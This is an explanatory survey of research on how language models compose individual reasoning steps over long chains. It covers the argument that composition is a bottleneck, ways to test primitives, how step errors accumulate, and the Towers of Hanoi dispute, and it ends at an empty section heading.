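# Reasoning primitives and their composition over long horizons in language models

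## The claim, and the terms it rests on

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on the claim that, on longer problems, large language models fail at composing steps they carry out well individually. Researchers use the term *reasoning primitive* for a single reasoning step treated as indivisible in a given task, such as recalling one date, adding two digits or deleting one item from a list. They also call it a "skill" or "atomic skill". *Composition* means selecting primitives, ordering them and connecting them so that the output of one serves as the input to another. A *chain* is a sequence of such dependent steps that leads to one final answer, and its *horizon* is the number of steps in it.

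Two simple functions on strings of letters illustrate the claim. The first, *wrap*, puts marks around every character, so "hello" becomes "«h»«e»«l»«l»«o»". The second, *squeeze*, deletes any character that repeats the one to its left, so "hello" becomes "helo". Suppose a model gets both right on nearly any word, and is then asked to apply *squeeze* to "hello" and *wrap* to the result. The correct answer is "«h»«e»«l»«o»". The model might answer "helo", which is the result of *squeeze* alone. Or it might answer "«h»«e»«l»«l»«o»", which is the result of applying *wrap* first, because the marks separate the two l's and leave *squeeze* nothing to delete. Either wrong answer could come from a model that wraps and squeezes correctly but fails to combine the two as asked. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with functions like these. After practice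 on single functions alone, the model solved about 90% of the single-function problems and fewer than 25% of those with two.

### Policies, training methods and scores

A *policy* is a rule that picks the next step given everything that has happened so far. A language model is a policy over text. It reads the prompt and whatever it has already written, then gives each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) a probability. A sampling program draws one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. One reasoning step usually takes many tokens. If the model writes out "helo" on the way to its answer, those letters are part of its input when it applies *wrap*. A model that must give the final string at once has to do both operations in its internal computation. Results on composition often depend on whether the model can write out its intermediate steps.

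Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a large body of text, and then train the resulting policy further. *Supervised fine-tuning* imitates existing solutions, whether written by people, a program or another model, by raising the probability of each token in them. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes its own solutions, an automatic check discards those with a wrong final answer, and the training imitates the rest. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RL) also starts from the model's own attempts. The model samples several answers to a problem, the check marks each one right or wrong, and the update makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The next round samples new answers from the updated model. RL therefore needs a way to check the final answer but no worked solutions. If the model never solves a problem, neither RL nor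 rejection fine-tuning has a correct solution to learn from.

All of these methods can run on single steps (*primitive training*) or on problems that chain several steps (*composed training*). Comparing the two is the main experimental tool in the field.

The simplest score is the share of problems that a model gets right in one attempt. *Pass@k* is the share for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt scores 5% on pass@1 and about 96% on pass@64. A low pass@1 with a high pass@64 means that the model can produce the right answer but seldom does, and training may only have to make it more frequent. If the score stays near zero even for a large k, the model is more likely to be missing something. Pass@k loses its meaning as k grows without limit because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, any reasonable model would in theory eventually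 produce the right answer. They use values of k up to about a thousand.

### The argument

The claim that composition limits a model rests on four premises.

1. The model carries out each required primitive reliably on its own.
2. It fails on new chains of those primitives.
3. It fails more often than step errors, multiplied along the chain, would predict.
4. Training on chains, without adding any primitive, removes much of the failure.

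If all four premises hold for one model on one kind of problem, then composition is the bottleneck there. Each premise rules out a rival explanation, and an experiment can show that the premise is false.

The alternative to premise 1 is that the model doesn't know the facts. A model that cannot tell whether the telephone or flight came first may lack the dates. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which uses this example, counts a fact as available only if the model gives it correctly and consistently under several rewordings. It then also poses each sub-question by itself. Three pre-trained models without post-training had stable access to fewer than 15% of the facts, and almost none of the chained questions passed the check, so these models' results on chains are not evidence about composition. Premise 1 fails whenever such a check shows that the model doesn't know the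 parts reliably. A single right answer per part is too lenient a check, because in the study's post-trained models, 15% to 44% of the cases that passed it failed the stricter one.

If a model solved new chains at about the rate that its accuracy on the parts allows, that would refute premise 2. The chains must be new because a model may answer a familiar question without composing the steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked at the internal layers of a small Llama model while it answered two-step questions. When it gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, they could detect the English opposite in the layers before the Spanish word appeared. But when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they could find no trace of the director. The model may have associated the film directly with the year. So good results on familiar questions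 don't refute the premise, and a fair test needs chains that the training data cannot have contained. This is why some experimenters invent functions and give them meaningless names.

Premise 3 is false if a model's accuracy on chains matches the product of its step accuracies. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a chain of a hundred steps succeeds about 37% of the time. A model that scored 37% on such chains would have no separate problem with composition, and making each step more accurate would be enough to fix its failures. For the string functions above, the product would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, but the model scored below 25%.

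*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) makes this comparison directly. Its skills are small blocks of learned input vectors, each of which makes an otherwise unchanged model perform one operation on a string of digits, such as shifting it left or swapping adjacent pairs. The test placed two blocks, in the right order, before the same input and required the model to give the combined result. For all 27 ordered pairs, on all four models, accuracy was significantly below the product of the two separate accuracies, and average accuracy per model ranged from 0.9% to 6.4%. When the operations were run in two calls, with the first output passed to the second as text, the averages were 88.2% to 100%. The product can therefore greatly overestimate combined accuracy. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the blocks had not been trained together, and the same blocks combined almost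 perfectly with operations included in their training. The models were also given the steps and their order, although choosing and ordering steps is half of what composition means.

A harder objection to premise 3 is that *p* usually comes from steps tested in isolation, on inputs the experimenter picked. Inside a chain, the inputs are whatever the earlier steps produced, and some of these may be rare in single-step practice. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the failure rate on chains by the error rate on isolated steps times a factor that grows when correct chains lead to situations the isolated steps seldom covered. So a chain can fail far more often than *p*ⁿ suggests because one step fails on an unusual input. Whether that counts as a failure of composition or as a primitive the model never fully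 had depends on how broadly one defines the primitive, which the argument alone does not determine.

Premise 4 would be refuted if composed training left the failure in place, if primitive training removed just as much of it, or if composed training helped only by improving the single steps. In an experiment by He and colleagues, one copy of a model received RL on single insertions and deletions in data structures such as arrays and search trees, and another received RL on sequences of these operations, for the same number of training steps. Training on sequences clearly raised accuracy on sequences, and it also raised accuracy on single operations. Training on single operations improved those about as much but did little or nothing for mixed sequences, so better single steps cannot fully explain the gain. An intervention by Yu and colleagues gives clearer evidence of this. RL on chained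 questions about dates cut the failure rate at a depth of four facts by 45 to 62 percentage points, while the stability of the facts themselves changed by one to three points.

The gains from the same intervention carried over only weakly to chain lengths left out of training. A sceptic could argue that the model had learned to handle chains of a certain length but still couldn't compose in any general sense. On this evidence, the phrase "much of the failure" in premise 4 is safe for chains like those in training and doubtful beyond them.

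The conclusion also has to specify whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. When Yu and colleagues let their models do this, the failures that had survived both of their checks fell to between a third and a fifth of the earlier rate. A model may be unable to compose two facts when it answers directly but compose them well in writing, so "composition is the bottleneck" can be true only of direct answers.

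### Earlier forms of the question

The worry is older than language models. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is *systematic*. In an example from *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), a person who knows what "run", "jump" and "run twice" mean also knows what "jump twice" means. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks worked by association and could not capture this. They made no measurements, and according to *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), thirty years of attempts to prove them wrong had produced inconclusive evidence.

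Reinforcement learning has its own version of the idea in the *options framework* of Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999). An option is a reusable multi-step action with its own inner policy, a condition for starting and a condition for stopping. A higher policy chooses among options instead of single moves. This was a mathematical framework more than an empirical finding. A language model usually doesn't have these separate layers. One network both chooses the step and executes it, so it is hard to tell a bad choice from a bad execution.

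Lake and Baroni built SCAN to test systematicity. It has 20,910 commands, such as "jump around left twice", each with one correct sequence of actions. Their recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, scored up to 99.8% on a random selection of unseen commands, but at most 20.8% on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training. When the training data showed "jump" only by itself and the other verbs in every combination, the best network got 1.2% of the combined "jump" commands right. Adding 32 combined "jump" commands to the training data raised its score to 88.4%, a small-scale example of premise 4.

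Later networks did better on SCAN. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a large improvement over other recurrent designs. Convolutional networks also improved, though *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were still unsystematic. *Jump to better conclusions* argues that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation.

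Press and colleagues (2022) studied the question in language models by measuring the *compositionality gap*. Of the two-step questions for which a model answers each step correctly, this is the share for which it still gets the combined question wrong. They found such a gap throughout the GPT-3 family, on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it again on newer models and a wider range of tasks. It shrank from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning before answering seems to have helped more than size did. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons first, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, although both are closed systems and the cause is hard to determine.

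*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on tasks with longer chains of steps: multi-digit multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a dynamic-programming problem. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. All three models predate RL training on long written reasoning, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the error analysis remains more useful. Dziri and colleagues drew each solution as a graph of intermediate results and separated *local errors*, where the model computes a wrong result from correct inputs, from *propagation errors*, where it computes correctly from inputs that are already wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common, and Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models could perform single steps but failed to plan and compose them. However, an accumulation of single-step errors would produce the same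 pattern, because one early mistake puts wrong inputs into every result that depends on it, even if the model performs every later step correctly. The paper's own theorems derive the collapse on large problems from a fixed rate of step errors. *Faith and Fate* is therefore good evidence for premise 2, but it leaves open whether the models failed more often than their single-step errors would explain.

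## What counts as a reasoning primitive, and how to test whether a model has it

To test whether a model fails more often than its single-step errors would explain, a researcher needs a list of the steps and the model's accuracy on each. Some researchers write the list of operations themselves. Others look for habits in the text that models produce, patterns in a model's internal activity, or recurring steps in the records of agents (programs in which a language model acts repeatedly and reads the results). Researchers call all of these primitives, but only some of them have an accuracy.

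### Operations and habits of reasoning

The simplest primitive is an operation the experimenter invents. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so that 9 becomes 2. F turns 41728 into 17284, and G turns that into 47284. The primitives are known in advance because Qu builds every problem from them, and a program can check each intermediate string. The effect of lacking one is also easy to show. Three small models that Qu trained on F alone performed F perfectly but never performed G, and they solved none of 150 problems that mixed the two, with 64 attempts at each.

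An invented operation can also be very broad. *LIME* (2021) takes its primitives from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that there are three kinds of reasoning. It has one synthetic task for each. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Abduction infers the case from the rule and the result. Induction infers the rule from the case and the result, as when someone sees that some beans from a bag are white and concludes that all the beans in the bag are white. A model's score on a primitive as broad as "deduction" would give little idea of which step in a particular problem it will get wrong.

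Other researchers use "primitive" to mean a habit of problem solving. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why two models of the same size improved by such different amounts after the same RL. Both played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started at a similarly low level, but after 250 training steps Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

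Gandhi and colleagues chose four behaviours by hand: *verification* (checking a result), *backtracking* (dropping an approach that isn't working), *subgoal setting* (naming an intermediate target) and *backward chaining* (working back from the goal). They used GPT-4o-mini to identify these behaviours in the models' outputs, and found that Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before RL began. They then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the behaviours. After the same RL as before, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Fine-tuning on examples with no reasoning, or with placeholder tokens to make up the length, left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement. Solutions that displayed the behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

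This is good evidence that such behaviours help a model learn, at least for small models in one game. The evidence for this list is weaker. When the examples showed all four behaviours, RL strengthened backtracking and verification while the other two declined. Gandhi and colleagues also say the list is not exhaustive. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) sorts passages of 80 to 250 tokens into nine classes, including planning, computing and backtracking.

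*Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Zeng et al., 2025) presents a method, Tailor, that generates a list of primitives automatically. Each primitive is a pattern of thinking, such as working from the top down or from the bottom up, written as an instruction that accompanies the problem and changes the reasoning that follows. A larger teacher model, DeepSeek-V3, reads a small student model's failed solutions, identifies the errors and writes instructions meant to correct them. The teacher then solves practice problems, following a randomly drawn instruction each time, and the student trains on 8,000 of these solutions before reinforcement learning begins.

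Yao and colleagues tested Tailor on grade-school mathematics and on puzzles about working out who is lying. Students prepared with Tailor generally did best after RL, although one with half a billion parameters did slightly better on the mathematics with the four behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues had chosen. Program-generated solutions prepared students badly for RL, even though every line was correct. Results after RL improved when Yao and colleagues raised the number of instructions from 4 to 25 and kept the number of training solutions constant. This is stronger evidence that variety helps than that any single item on the list does.

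Habits like these are not steps in the sense premise 1 requires. Backtracking, for example, has no single correct output for a given input, so it has no step accuracy to multiply along a chain. A model without these habits may be able to carry out every step of a solution but still be poor at searching for one.

### Steps found inside a model and in agents' records

The text a model writes may also be a poor guide to the computation behind it. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) extracts recurring patterns from models' reasoning, but treats them as observable regularities and not as direct evidence of the hidden mechanism. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) look for primitives in the mechanism itself. They define a primitive as a minimal computational operation observed in a reasoning process. One example is finding a city's nearest neighbour in the travelling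 salesperson problem, where the task is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities.

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Lippl and colleagues recorded the activations at one layer of Microsoft's Phi-4 while it solved problems, then used a standard algorithm to sort them into 50 clusters. They guessed which operation each cluster stood for by looking at its tokens and the surrounding text. To test a guess, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads (the parts of the model that move information between positions in the text) over the cluster's tokens, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it worked on a new problem. If the guess was right, the model should have used that operation more often.

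The vector for the nearest-neighbour step raised the share of tours constructed that way by 56%. The vector for generating a path raised the number of distinct valid tours by 144%, and one for checking raised the number of verification words by 707%. Each figure is the largest effect across several layers and injection strengths, so a typical injection has a smaller effect. The vectors also had side effects, such as the nearest-neighbour vector roughly doubling the number of verification words. Still, each behaviour responded most strongly to a vector whose supposed role matched it.

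Some vectors could be combined. Adding a vector for finding the last node of a path to one for picking the node with the higher reward let Llama-3-8B perform the joint task without examples almost as well as it did with them. The same addition failed in some other models. These experiments are good evidence that an internal state can trigger a step, but they mostly measure how often or how early the step appears, rather than whether the model performs it correctly.

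Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, extract routines from an agent's attempts at training problems, using only the attempts that reached the correct answer. A language model gives each step in these attempts a short label, such as "verify alibi consistency", and merges synonyms if there are too many labels. It then writes a routine for each of the most frequent labels, up to five. Each routine has a name, a fixed input and output format, and a description in ordinary language. The agent decides when to call a routine, and a separate model call carries out the description and returns the result, so the agent can treat the routine as indivisible.

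Across five tasks, including murder mysteries and meeting scheduling, the routines raised average accuracy from 38.8% to 67.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 68.2% to 77.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of this gain came from the separate calls. When the agent instead read the same descriptions in its own context, it averaged only 51.8% with DeepSeek and 66.1% with Gemini. The content of the routines mattered too. In a further test with Gemini, replacing each description with a generic instruction lowered the average from 78.4% to 67.7%, slightly below the agent's average without routines.

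Lei and colleagues check only final answers, so an unreliable routine can enter the library. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar library in which each primitive has its own automatic check and a fallback output if the check fails. Such a library could provide a pass rate for each primitive, which is closer to what a test of composition needs, though an output may pass its check and still be wrong.

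### Testing the parts and the chain

Qu proposes a way to measure whether a model has the primitives on a given list. The tester takes a verified solution and cuts it into an ordered series of primitives. For each one, the model receives the correct intermediate state and the name of the operation to perform, so it doesn't have to choose a step or carry an earlier result forward. The tester then records how often the model performs the operation correctly. Qu calls the lowest of these rates the *atomic primitive coverage* of the problem:

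c(x) = min_j q_j(x)

Here x is the problem, j runs over the primitives in its solution, and q_j is the probability that the model executes primitive j correctly. If three primitives score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.40, coverage is the minimum, 0.40. Their average, 0.79, would hide that a chain needing all three will usually fail at the third. One badly worded test can pull the minimum down, so Qu also reports aggregate rates.

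Coverage deliberately excludes composition, so Qu uses a *handoff curve* to account for it. The tester gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures the probability, H(t), that it completes the rest correctly. H(0) is the model's success rate without help, and H(t) − H(0) is the *composition gap* at step t.

Suppose a problem gives the string 41728 and requires F, then G, then F. The correct results after each step are 17284, 47284 and 72844. Suppose also that the model scores 0.98 on F and 0.95 on G in isolation, so coverage is 0.95. The table compares invented completion rates for this model with the rates predicted by multiplying its isolated accuracies over the remaining steps.

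| Steps supplied (t) | Current string | Predicted completion | Measured completion, H(t) | Gap, H(t) − H(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41728 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 1 | 17284 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 47284 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Supplying the first step barely helps this model, but supplying the second removes nearly all of the failure. H(1) is a quarter of H(2), so the model seems to get the second step right only about a quarter of the time inside the problem, compared with 95% in isolation. To find out why the model fails in moving from F to G, the tester could supply 17284 again and add that the next operation is G. If success on that step rises to 95%, the model had lost track of which operation came next. If it stays low, the model cannot apply G in the middle of a problem even when told to use it.

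A gap can appear without a composition failure, because H(t) rises as fewer steps remain even for a model that makes only ordinary step errors. With ten steps at 80% each, H(t) would rise from 11% without help to 80% with nine steps supplied, a gap of 69 points. H(t) must therefore be compared with the predicted rates. In the earlier example, step errors account for about 7 of the 73 points. The supplied steps may also help by showing the model how to lay out its answer.

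In Qu's experiments, three models that had practised F and G separately performed both almost perfectly, yet none of them solved any of the 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts at each. Coverage was near 1, and the product of the step accuracies would have predicted success nearly every time. Qu's larger aim is to predict what RL can do for a model, but Qu concedes that the experiments do not yet establish that coverage predicts anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions already does.

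### A primitive that appears only inside chains

Another of Qu's results poses a problem for the coverage score. Qu took the models that had learned only F and trained them on 300 mixed problems, so that they saw G only in combination with F. When tested on G alone, they were still right only 0% or 1% of the time. Yet each model solved between 3 and 14 of the 150 new mixed problems, all of which required G, at least once in 64 attempts. Qu's program checks the intermediate strings as well as the final answer, so a right answer reached by wrong steps would not have counted.

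According to the coverage score, these models lack G, but some of their solutions use it correctly. This is probably because they learned G as part of a longer pattern, and a request for G alone is unlike anything in their training. The evidence is limited because at most 0.5% of their attempts succeeded, and a model that replaced the first digit at random would get G right one time in ten. RL later raised their success rate on mixed problems to between 17% and 40%, more than guessing would produce, but RL itself may have taught them G.

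Qu recommends reading the successful solutions when the two measurements conflict. If the solutions use a different method from the one the tester assumed, the list of primitives is wrong. If they use the assumed method, the isolated test is flawed. Solutions whose reasoning doesn't support the answer suggest a shortcut or memorised examples. For G, the tester could fix the test by giving the model a correct solution up to the point where G is needed and scoring only the next step.

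A failed test is poor evidence that a model lacks a primitive, unless tests in several formats agree. A pass is better evidence that the model has it, but the bound of He and colleagues implies that this holds only for inputs like those in the test.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

The list of primitives also depends on how someone divides a solution into steps. For the same meeting-planning task, the method of Lei and colleagues produced five routines from DeepSeek-V3's records and only one from Gemini's. DeepSeek's routines set out the problem, look up travel times, propose a schedule, check constraints and judge whether a particular meeting is feasible, while Gemini's single routine produces the whole schedule. Both libraries improved on the agents that had supplied the records, from 32% to 51% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 80% for Gemini. Planning a day of meetings is therefore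 a composition of several primitives on DeepSeek's list but a single primitive on Gemini's.

Automatic clustering doesn't settle which operations count as primitives. For the library in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, an algorithm sorted 3,141 segments of agents' records into 35 clusters, and a language model then decided which operations the clusters contained. A single primitive drew on as many as 14 clusters, and a single cluster contributed to as many as 14 primitives.

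The same errors can look like a missing primitive or a failure of composition, depending on how the task is divided into primitives. Suppose a model multiplies two-digit numbers correctly 60% of the time. If multiplication counts as one primitive, the model doesn't have that primitive reliably. But if the primitives are single-digit products, additions and carries, and the model gets each right 99% of the time, it should solve a problem that takes ten of them about 90% of the time. Its 60% accuracy then looks like a failure of composition.

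Lippl and colleagues suggest a causal criterion, that primitives should be at a level an experimenter can induce. They could induce a nearest-neighbour step, but think it unlikely that anyone could induce a step that finds the nearest neighbour of only the second city. This criterion excludes arbitrary pieces of a computation but still allows several levels. They accept that some of their primitives may split into smaller ones, and they found that primitives also group into larger units.

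Qu advises considering every valid way of dividing the solution. A composition failure is more convincing if it appears under several reasonable divisions than if it depends on only one. The tester should also fix the list of primitives before looking at the model's failures, because otherwise they can always keep dividing the solution until the model passes every piece. Synthetic tasks avoid much of this difficulty, since the experimenter decides which operations the model practises as units.

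### Whether choosing a step is itself a primitive

The most serious objection is that part of composition could itself count as a primitive. Composing requires choosing the next operation and giving it the right input, which a model can also do well or badly, and nothing in the word "primitive" rules this out. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu et al., 2026) counts routing, meaning the way intermediate results pass from step to step, as an atomic module alongside skills. Two of the behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues studied, subgoal setting and backward chaining, are ways of deciding what to do next. If these are primitives, a model that chooses badly lacks one, and it would be contradictory to say that a model has every primitive but cannot compose them.

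The best reply is to define "primitive" and "composition" by what the tester supplies. A primitive is an operation the model can execute when given the correct state and the operation's name. Composition is what the model must add when given only the problem. These definitions make the description consistent, because a model can pass one test and fail the other. Qu's models, for example, performed F and G almost perfectly but solved no mixed problem.

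Choosing which operation to apply could also be called a primitive, in which case those models had the operations but lacked the routing. The finding is the same under either description, and more separate practice on F and G has almost nothing left to improve. Kong and colleagues report that when they withheld a skill or a routing mechanism from RL, only training on chains containing it repaired the gap, while practice in isolation did not. Because this held for both skills and routing, it supports training on chains but doesn't show a sharp boundary between skills and routing.

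The reply has a limit, because a language model that picked the right next token in every context along the chain would complete the chain. Every composition failure is therefore also a wrong step at some particular point, and a test that reproduced the whole problem and all the text before that point would reveal it. It counts as a composition failure because the model gets the step right when the tester removes the surrounding problem and names the operation. Researchers who give the model different amounts of help can therefore classify the same failure differently, even if they agree on everything the model did.

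## How small step errors accumulate over a long chain

A model can fail on long chains even if it composes steps well. If each step occasionally goes wrong, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong, longer chains fail more often simply because they contain more steps. This is the main alternative explanation to the claim that composition is the bottleneck, and experiments can test its numerical prediction.

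### From step accuracy to horizon

The prediction is the product rule behind premise 3. It assumes that the step accuracy *p* is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that the model never repairs a mistake. For a chain of *T* steps it gives

P(success) = p^T

The horizon at success rate *s* is the chain length at which this probability has fallen to *s*. Setting p^T = s and taking logarithms gives T ln p = ln s, so

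H_s = ln s / ln p

With a step accuracy of 0.99, the 50% horizon is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 steps. At 0.999, it is about 693 steps.

| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 2 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 223 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

When the per-step accuracy *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon (the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error) is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so a tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon ten times longer. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% achieves this, but adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that benchmarks made of short tasks can suggest that progress is slowing while the length of task a model can complete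 is still growing fast.

Pessimists use the same formula to argue that language models are bound to go wrong in long outputs, because they risk an error at every token. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become more predictable as the text grows. If they are right, *T* should count only the few points where the model makes a real decision, because counting every token would make the predicted decline far too steep.

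### Long chains with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can carry out a task that requires no planning and no recall from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn gives the model one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and 57.

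Four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three Gemma3 models, with 4 to 27 billion, did the task by answering directly, without written reasoning. Every model except the two smallest was nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without any mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

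These results are worse than small, steady errors would produce. At 99% accuracy per turn, 86% of runs would still be free of mistakes after 15 turns. For that share to fall below half, accuracy must average less than about 95.5% per turn. The first turn is easy because it adds a number to zero and so tests only the lookup. But Sinha and colleagues also tested lookup and addition separately, and the models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two random numbers, even over long runs. Accuracy declined slowly when the models received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total. It was lowest when they had to look up the numbers and keep the total together.

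Sinha and colleagues call these failures of *execution* (carrying out a plan) rather than *planning* (deciding on the steps and their order). This distinction differs from the one between step errors and composition, because composition includes selecting, ordering and connecting steps, and a supplied plan only selects and orders them. The model still has to connect them by carrying the total from one turn to the next, so some failures of execution are also failures of composition.

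### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

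Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. A plausible cause is that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong totals another wrong total is a likely continuation. For three much larger models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B), length alone barely reduced accuracy over 100 turns, but errors in the history still did.

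However, self-conditioning cannot explain a run's first mistake, because until then the history contains no errors to imitate. A run counted as a success only as long as every total so far was right, so the early drop in Qwen3-32B's success rate must have another cause, such as length or the difficulty of keeping the running total. After the first mistake, self-conditioning makes recovery less likely.

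Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which are trained with RL to write out long reasoning before each answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, RL rewards correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to produce the most likely continuation of the text. Second, the thinking from earlier turns is removed from the context, so the model works through each turn without its earlier reasoning. In the reasoning they inspected, the model did not refer back to its earlier answers.

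Non-thinking models made fewer errors over long runs when they saw only the most recent turns, which supports the second reason. Gemma3 models that were only prompted to reason step by step still showed self-conditioning. Because these models both lacked the RL training and kept their earlier reasoning in context, this result doesn't show which of the two reasons matters more. Telling models to check their previous total at each turn did not reliably help. The checks used up the available context, and the thinking models often failed at the check itself, sometimes through arithmetic mistakes.

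Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words a model could be given at once while still getting at least 80% of the totals right. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not handle more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's figure would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude's about one in 1,900. These are rough figures for models from 2025, with only 20 to 50 trials each. A model can add a list of numbers in any order, so this version of the task is not a strict chain.

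Other evidence suggests that step errors are not independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on repetitive tasks, accuracy stays nearly perfect up to a certain length and then drops to zero faster than p^T predicts. The study models this pattern with an error rate that rises with sequence length. Accumulating errors may therefore explain many failures on long chains even where p^T gives the wrong accuracy.

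### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long chains concerns the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

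In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on this puzzle and three others. They asked for a complete list of moves and checked it with a simulator. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond that their accuracy fell to almost zero. As they approached this point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. The team concluded that such models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

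The collapse looks sudden partly because the graphs plot accuracy against the number of disks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so with a constant error rate per move, it roughly squares the probability of success. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts. Squaring that gives about 3% for nine disks, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts, and its accuracy did collapse there. A constant error rate of about 0.7% per move would be enough to produce both results.

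A constant error rate fits the position of the first mistake less well. At a constant rate, the first mistake would tend to come after the same number of moves regardless of the puzzle's size. But Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. The size of the puzzle seems to have affected even the early moves.

Shojaee and colleagues then added a procedure for solving the puzzle to the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same point. This is good evidence that the models were not failing for lack of a method, but weaker evidence that they fail at just following instructions, because the procedure is recursive and doesn't list the moves. To move eight disks, the model must move the top seven out of the way, move the largest, and then move the seven back on top, and moving seven disks expands in the same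 way. The model must keep track of where it is in this expansion to know the next move. Shojaee and colleagues got the same result on Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, but the procedure they supplied there was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find the solution.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplies a simpler rule for finding which disk to move. The model writes the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counting from the right, gives the disk. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disk. The model had to give a growing number of opening moves in a ten-disk puzzle, and its accuracy declined along the curve that the paper predicts if small random errors accumulate. The rival explanation therefore fits the results well when the next step is this easy to determine.

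### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

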